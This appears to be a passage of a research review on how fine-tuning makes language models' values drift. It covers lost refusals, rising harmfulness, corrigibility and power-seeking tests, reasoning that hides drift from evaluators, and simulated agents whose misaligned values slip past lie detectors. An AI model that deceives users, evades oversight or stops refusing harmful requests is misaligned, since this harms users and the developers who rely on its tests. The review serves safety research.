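In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) varied the answers in the training data instead of the overlap. They measured values as opinions, using 550 questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The questions covered 11 disputed topics. A second model judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

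They first ran SFT on four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains model-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions, but about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive, and the models learned these tendencies. On immigration, the smallest Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer after training on WildChat, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. After Alpaca, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

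Preference training on two standard datasets changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but some of their figures show larger changes. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points with PPO, a common form of RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a simpler method related to DPO. On abortion, no method moved any score by more than 13 points.

The researchers think this happens because the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference data mostly differ in style and express much the same opinion. To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive answer as preferred. DPO then raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes KL divergence from the model it starts with, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. When the researchers marked the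 opposing answers as preferred instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because few of the model's earlier answers had taken that side.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* finds something similar in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating in a programming task. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

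SFT thus seems to strongly influence a model's values, both when the model first acquires them and when it later learns something else. Reinforcement learning seems to change them less, unless its rewards favour different values.

### Similar situations that call for a different response

The results broadly fit the earlier prediction that values are most vulnerable to drift when a new task involves situations where those values apply but rewards a different response. However, none of the results fully tests this prediction.

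Bhatia's experiments with synthetic preferences give the clearest evidence about the response. DPO changed the model's opinions a great deal when the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides, but the opinions changed little when both answers expressed the same one. The researchers were deliberately training the model to take a side, however, whereas a shop that trains its assistant to sell wants to know what happens to dispositions that nobody meant to train.

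Zhang's measurements support the role of overlap inside the network, and Hsiung's behavioural results support it more weakly. Hsiung's safety examples train a model to refuse, while everyday instructions train it to comply, so refusals should be vulnerable to drift when the two kinds of examples are highly similar. However, Hsiung's similarity score covers each request and its answer together, so it can't separate similar situations from similar responses, and the theory makes opposite predictions for the two.

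In one model that Elcock and colleagues tested, instruction following got steadily worse. They suggest that it conflicts directly with learning to reproduce worked solutions, which is plausible, but they identified the conflict after seeing the result. The changes in attitudes to power and in refusal of harmful requests are harder to explain, since mathematics problems rarely involve either. The model may represent these situations and mathematics problems more similarly than their subjects suggest. Or the training may have weakened the model's ability to distinguish between possible responses, without rewarding a different one. Elcock and colleagues measured how each disposition's internal representation changed, but not how much it overlapped with the new task beforehand.

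RLVR's small drift is easier to explain, since it reinforces answers that the model already gives some of the time.

### What the tests miss

Elcock's largest model has 8 billion weights, Hsiung's 13 billion and Zhang's 32 billion, all far smaller than leading commercial models. A wider survey suggests that averages over a few training runs may be a poor guide to any particular model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models, built on models with 12 or 14 billion weights. They measured willingness to help with harmful requests in 13 categories. Within a category, the differences between models were often larger than the average shift.

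The tests of power-seeking and corrigibility are a weak point in Elcock's study. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and B after a question such as whether it would accept being modified, without having it write an answer or take an action. A model could choose the modest answer and still keep access to a customer's account that it no longer needs, or choose the ambitious answer and never act on it.

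In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. He then asked them, in many different wordings, whether they would take more resources than a task needed and whether they would accept being stopped, and measured drift from their written answers. Training on correct advice changed these answers little. When all the advice was harmful, the larger model gave the proper answer about resources 12 points less often than after correct advice.

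That model can reason before it answers, and Kaplan found that this hid most of the drift. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model's answers about resources were only 1 point worse than after correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers were 30 points worse. Even meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide part of the difference. Elcock's letter tests leave no room for reasoning, so they could reveal drift that users of a reasoning model would rarely notice. A developer who tests only with reasoning switched on could release a model that behaves worse when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

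Kaplan also measured how much a model seems to drift when nothing has changed. On the questions about resources, two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. Part of RLVR's small average effect of 1.53 points may also be noise. Most of Elcock's tests are larger than Kaplan's, but two of the tests for invented facts have only 250 prompts each. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven dispositions did not change, although two of the seven clearly did.

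None of the four main studies retested a model after giving it a few reminders of its old behaviour, which would help to show whether a value was really lost. In Elcock's models, sycophancy partly recovered without any training aimed at it, which suggests that some of the change was not a permanent loss. But the models' internal activity kept changing, so they may have produced similar answers in a different way, and the answers might not stay similar in other situations.

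## Whether values stay separate from new tasks over long training

Mathematics problems rarely call for honesty with a customer or for refusing a dangerous request. Training on them might therefore change the weights in directions that the model's values don't depend on, and the model could continue for months without harm to those values. Similarly, the far networks in the plant experiment kept rule A because they learned task B in a separate plane.

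### Why unrelated updates should miss

Large models seem to have plenty of room to keep values separate from new tasks. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights, and one of its values depends on only 100 of the 3 billion independent directions in which those weights can move. An update in a random direction has, on average, one thirty-millionth of its squared length in those 100 directions. Damage to the value grows with the squared length in those directions, so a random update does about one thirty-millionth of the damage of an equally long update confined to them. Repeating random updates doesn't change this proportion.

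In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton prove a version of this result but argue that it is falsely reassuring. Real updates follow the gradient of the new task, so they aren't random. Even if that gradient starts out perpendicular to everything a value depends on, it can stop being perpendicular as the weights change.

Springer and colleagues identify the sensitive directions with the full Fisher information matrix, which also covers combined changes to several weights. For a value in a language model, they measure loss as the fall in the average log probability the model gives to ideal answers. Near the starting point, moving a distance s in a direction with Fisher information F causes a loss of about ½ × F × s². The few directions with the highest Fisher information form the sensitive subspace.

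### How a curved path gets there

Imagine a shop's assistant with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The first controls how much it knows about the products, and the second how far it exaggerates. Honesty requires y = 0, and the loss of honesty is ½y². Sales training reduces the error

−x − xy

Knowledge lowers this error by itself, but exaggeration lowers it only for products that the assistant knows about. Gradient descent therefore raises knowledge, x, at a rate of 1 + y, and exaggeration, y, at a rate of x. At the start, x is zero, so y doesn't change, and a developer who checked the first update would find it perpendicular to the honesty direction. Once the assistant knows something, exaggeration also lowers the error, and y starts to rise.

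After a short training time t (the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate), x is about t and y is about t²/2. The loss of honesty is then ½ × (t²/2)², or t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 2⁴ = 16.

| Training time (t) | Knowledge (x) | Exaggeration (y) | Loss of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.00020 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.0033 |
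| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.337 | 0.057 |

For a large model, the weights' displacement after time t is approximately

−t × g + (t²/2) × Hg

where g is the new task's gradient at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term misses the sensitive subspace if g is perpendicular to it. The second can still enter it, and Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling. They write γ for its strength, so displacement in the sensitive subspace grows as γt²/2 and the loss as γ²t⁴/8. If the gradient points partly into the subspace from the start, the damage begins sooner and grows as t², so doubling the time multiplies it by only four.

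### What the fourth-power law assumes

The derivation starts from a model whose answers already match the ideal ones exactly, though an appendix relaxes this to a weaker condition near the starting point. It also treats training as a smooth path, although real training happens in separate steps. Most importantly, it ignores everything beyond the second term of the displacement, so the law covers only an early period of unspecified length and can't be used to predict what happens to a model that has been learning for a year.

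The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that grows as t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term that is supposed to remain. This can matter even in the shop example. Suppose stronger recommendations become honest as the assistant learns more, so that the loss is ½(y − x²/2)² instead of ½y². The sensitive direction, the initial gradient and the curvature coupling are unchanged. But at t = 0.4 the loss is about 0.000005, some 600 times smaller than with the original loss function, because the region of honest behaviour curves along with the path. So the paper's three conditions (a small sensitive subspace, a perpendicular start and curvature coupling) make damage possible, rather than inevitable as the paper claims.

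The paper also argues that existing defences fail because they remove only the part of an update that looks harmful at the start of training. However, its main theorem describes ordinary training without any defence. A developer who held y at 0 throughout training would keep the first assistant honest, though it would make fewer sales. A defence like this would fail if the sensitive directions changed and the developer didn't track them.

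### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. In some runs they changed all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which takes less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. A separate model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives some of the results.

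| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The same kind of maths training made Qwen much more harmful but hardly affected Llama. Although the paper reports that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, two of Llama's LoRA scores did not change.

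To connect these scores to the theory, the researchers calculated how far each finished update extended into the sensitive subspace. When training changed all the weights, this overlap separated the harmful datasets from the benign ones with one exception, but it didn't separate them under LoRA. The calculation requires the finished weights, so developers can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training. It also can't distinguish an update that curved into the subspace from one that moved there directly. Nobody measured γ or tracked the loss over time, so the experiments support the idea of a sensitive subspace but don't test the fourth power.

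In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirm that refusal depends on few directions. The single strongest direction held 49% of the measured Fisher information for refusals and 27% for science questions. But alignment training had made the refusal directions about a hundred times less sensitive than in the original model, which fits poorly with the idea that values sit on a sharp ridge. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science. The law uses the Fisher information at the start, so its estimates could be badly wrong after even this little training.

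In the worst case, those 100 examples raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered from near zero to 85.7%. The results were similar whether the researchers chose examples whose gradients conflicted with safety, examples whose gradients didn't, or random examples. This is evidence that developers can't keep a model's values safe just by leaving out the conflicting examples.

The tendency to refuse remained, however. Inside the network, the signal for refusing still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose higher. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that training had disrupted the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. In that case the value was still present but overridden, and a few safety examples could restore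 its effect.

Values may not have directions of their own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the directions in which alignment training had changed five models most. They then trained the models on either maths or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each update in those directions improved maths skill and increased harmfulness more than keeping only the part in random directions. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part of the update in the same directions, both harmfulness and maths skill fell.

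These findings are compatible with a small sensitive subspace if it matters to many things besides safety. But learning a useful task would then also benefit from moving the weights in those directions, so blocking that movement would make the task harder to learn. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by rewriting the weights in a form that more clearly separates the parts that matter for safety from the parts that adapt to new tasks.

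### Recoveries and flat curves

A loss that grows as t⁴ reaches only a sixteenth of its final size halfway through training. In Elcock's Qwen model, most of the drop in instruction following had come by the first test, and sycophancy partly recovered, so neither curve looks like t⁴ growth.

These results don't contradict the law either. The first test may have come after the early period that the law covers, and instruction following may conflict directly with the new task, in which case the damage would start at once. A later recovery is possible because the law doesn't limit what happens after the early period. The law also concerns log probabilities. On a two-option test, a model's score can stay the same while its probabilities shift, then change suddenly when the second option becomes more likely than the first.

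RLVR's nearly flat results are even less informative. Elcock's SFT runs in maths used a higher learning rate and more updates than the RLVR runs, which made their t more than eight times as long. Other things being equal, the law would predict over 4,000 times as much loss from SFT. The average changes in score differed only about threefold, but the two methods also follow different gradients. RLVR might have stayed flat because its t was short, because its gradients had little curvature coupling, or because its updates stayed close to what the model already did.

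The law fits rises, falls and flat lines equally well, so it does not yet explain any of them. For now, its practical use is as a warning that a short trial with no visible harm may not predict what happens in a run ten times as long.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Another theory predicts where a model will drift as well as how fast. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, a tendency the paper calls elasticity. It compares the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to the amount of training data, so if pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, a small disturbance should change the aligned behaviour about 10,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

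The mathematics describes a model that fits all its data at once. A model that learns in sequence no longer trains on the old data, so the springs are more an analogy for continual learning than a derivation of its effects.

In a more direct test, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers produced lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example).

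A second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and after the first sharp drop the decline levelled off. The drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. A fourth-power curve has the opposite shape, starting slowly and then accelerating, but the fourth-power law doesn't apply here because the unsafe answers train directly against safety. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the models were reverting to their behaviour from before the safe training or just learning from the unsafe answers.

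Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, added a test with ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models lost their safety in this case too, and lost it faster if their safety training had been narrow, such as when every refusal followed one template. Conversely, models that had become misaligned returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless answers.

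Their theory explains both results with a rebound that, in its simplest form, equals

−p × C₊ + (1 − p) × C₋

where p is the probability of an aligned answer, and C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned answers are. C is 1 if there is only one possible answer and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones. If p is 0.9 and both kinds of answer have a C of 0.5, the rebound is −0.4, and if p is 0.1, it is +0.4. On this account the model is pulled away from whichever behaviour dominates, which isn't quite the same as a pull towards pretraining. Varied safety training lowers C₊ and so weakens the pull.

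The models also did not return completely to their earlier state. Huang and colleagues compared models that had gone back to about the same safety score after different amounts of safety training. Those with more safety training relearned safety faster, so some trace of it had survived. Misalignment also left a trace, since a model that had been misaligned and then repaired became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training. A company that undoes a bad update with more training, instead of restoring the old weights, may be left with a model that looks normal but is easier to corrupt.

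### Choosing examples by the size of their gradients

If some training examples pull a model back toward its pretrained behavior more than others, a developer could leave those out. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suspected that these were the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most. They trained two models on a fifth of a set of harmless instructions, chosen in different ways. Qwen answered 18.4% of harmful requests after training on the examples with the largest gradients, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for examples with middling gradients. The large-gradient version's outputs were also closer to those of the pretrained model, as expected from elasticity.

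The large-gradient examples had no harmful content. Many were requests to sort something into a category or answer a factual question in a few words, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens. Their gradients were large because the model usually gave long answers.

The resulting method needs no safety examples. In each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low error, calculates the gradients of the rest, and trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, usually a fifth of the batch. Bach and colleagues tested it on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over tests after each task.

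| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Perpendicular updates for each task | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selection did best on all three models but took one and a half times as long to train. Shrinking large gradients barely helped, with a success rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5, so the content of the examples seems to matter and not just the size of the steps. Perpendicular updates, which keep each task's weight changes at right angles to those of earlier tasks, cut the success rate by about half or more, even though the method wasn't designed to protect safety. This result offers some support for the hope that values can stay separate from new tasks.

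Part of the benefit of selection came from learning less. Ordinary training on medical questions raised Qwen3's medical score by 3.9 points, while training on the selected examples raised it by only 0.4. In maths, Qwen3 reached 69.9% with the selected examples and 76.6% with ordinary training. After all four tasks, however, the model trained on selected examples still scored 61.8% in maths, while the ordinarily trained model had fallen to 40.4%. The model trained on selected examples also finished ahead in reading comprehension, so the method did more than limit how much the model changed.

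Four tasks are a short sequence for a model meant to learn for months, and averages over them don't show whether safety was still falling at the end. Skills didn't change steadily. With ordinary training, Qwen2.5's maths score fell from 67.1% to 55.3% after the medical questions, then rose to 64.5% after reading comprehension.

### New goals or plain damage

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a much longer sequence in Redwood Research's essay *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* They hypothesize that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot. Random motion cools the pot because few arrangements of the molecules keep it warm while the room stays cold. Similarly, few settings of a model's weights are aligned, so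 random changes should lead away from them.

Developers can push back against drift in a model's values. In the essay's scenario, an agent with long-term memory keeps acquiring odd values, and its developers retrain it whenever their lie detectors go off. Retrained agents drift again, but the developers never correct an agent whose new values don't trigger the detectors, so agents with undetected values become more common over time.

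The essay also gives the best objection to this argument, which is that a misaligned model that passes every test is in a very particular state too, so random changes should disrupt it as readily as an aligned one. The hypothesis therefore needs a difference between the two, and the usual candidate is that many more goals are compatible with hiding misalignment than with being aligned. The researchers know of no experiment that has tested this. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly reasoned in benign ways.

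The simulations give mixed results. In one, a population of 10,000 agents drifts at different rates while developers remove those they catch. Alignment falls only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100. This happens because developers catch the fast-drifting agents early, leaving the stable ones. But if few agents were stable to begin with, a good deal of misalignment goes uncaught before the drift slows. In another simulation, each correction also makes the detector slightly less reliable, and alignment eventually collapses unless weakening the detector harms the model's other abilities.

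The researchers also fine-tuned two real models and asked them to choose between following the law and protecting themselves. A Llama model with 70 billion weights hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues call the results inconclusive and guess that their hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice.

A reply to the essay argues that breaking a model's fine-tuning should, by default, return it towards the behaviour of the pretrained model. The resulting behaviour might be incoherent or unpleasant, but the model wouldn't competently pursue a new goal. If a model does acquire such a goal because its training rewards finishing tasks, the reply doesn't count that as drift, because the model learned what it was trained for, which was something other than alignment. The reply allows that other designs might fail differently. In a system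 with separate parts for predicting the world and for judging outcomes, damage to the judging part could leave a capable agent with bad aims.

Most of the evidence on harmless fine-tuning favours the reply. Ji's and Bach's models moved towards their pretrained versions, and Guo's kept the signal for refusing. None showed signs of a new long-term goal, although the experiments mainly tested whether the models would answer harmful requests. Models with emergent misalignment are a partial exception because they didn't simply return to their pretrained behaviour, but they had learned from harmful examples.

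The reply is less reassuring for a model that keeps learning while in use. A return to pretrained behaviour can itself do harm, such as when the model helps someone make a poison, and the model can also learn bad behaviour from its new task. For example, a shop's AI assistant that is rewarded for each sale can become good at exaggerating.
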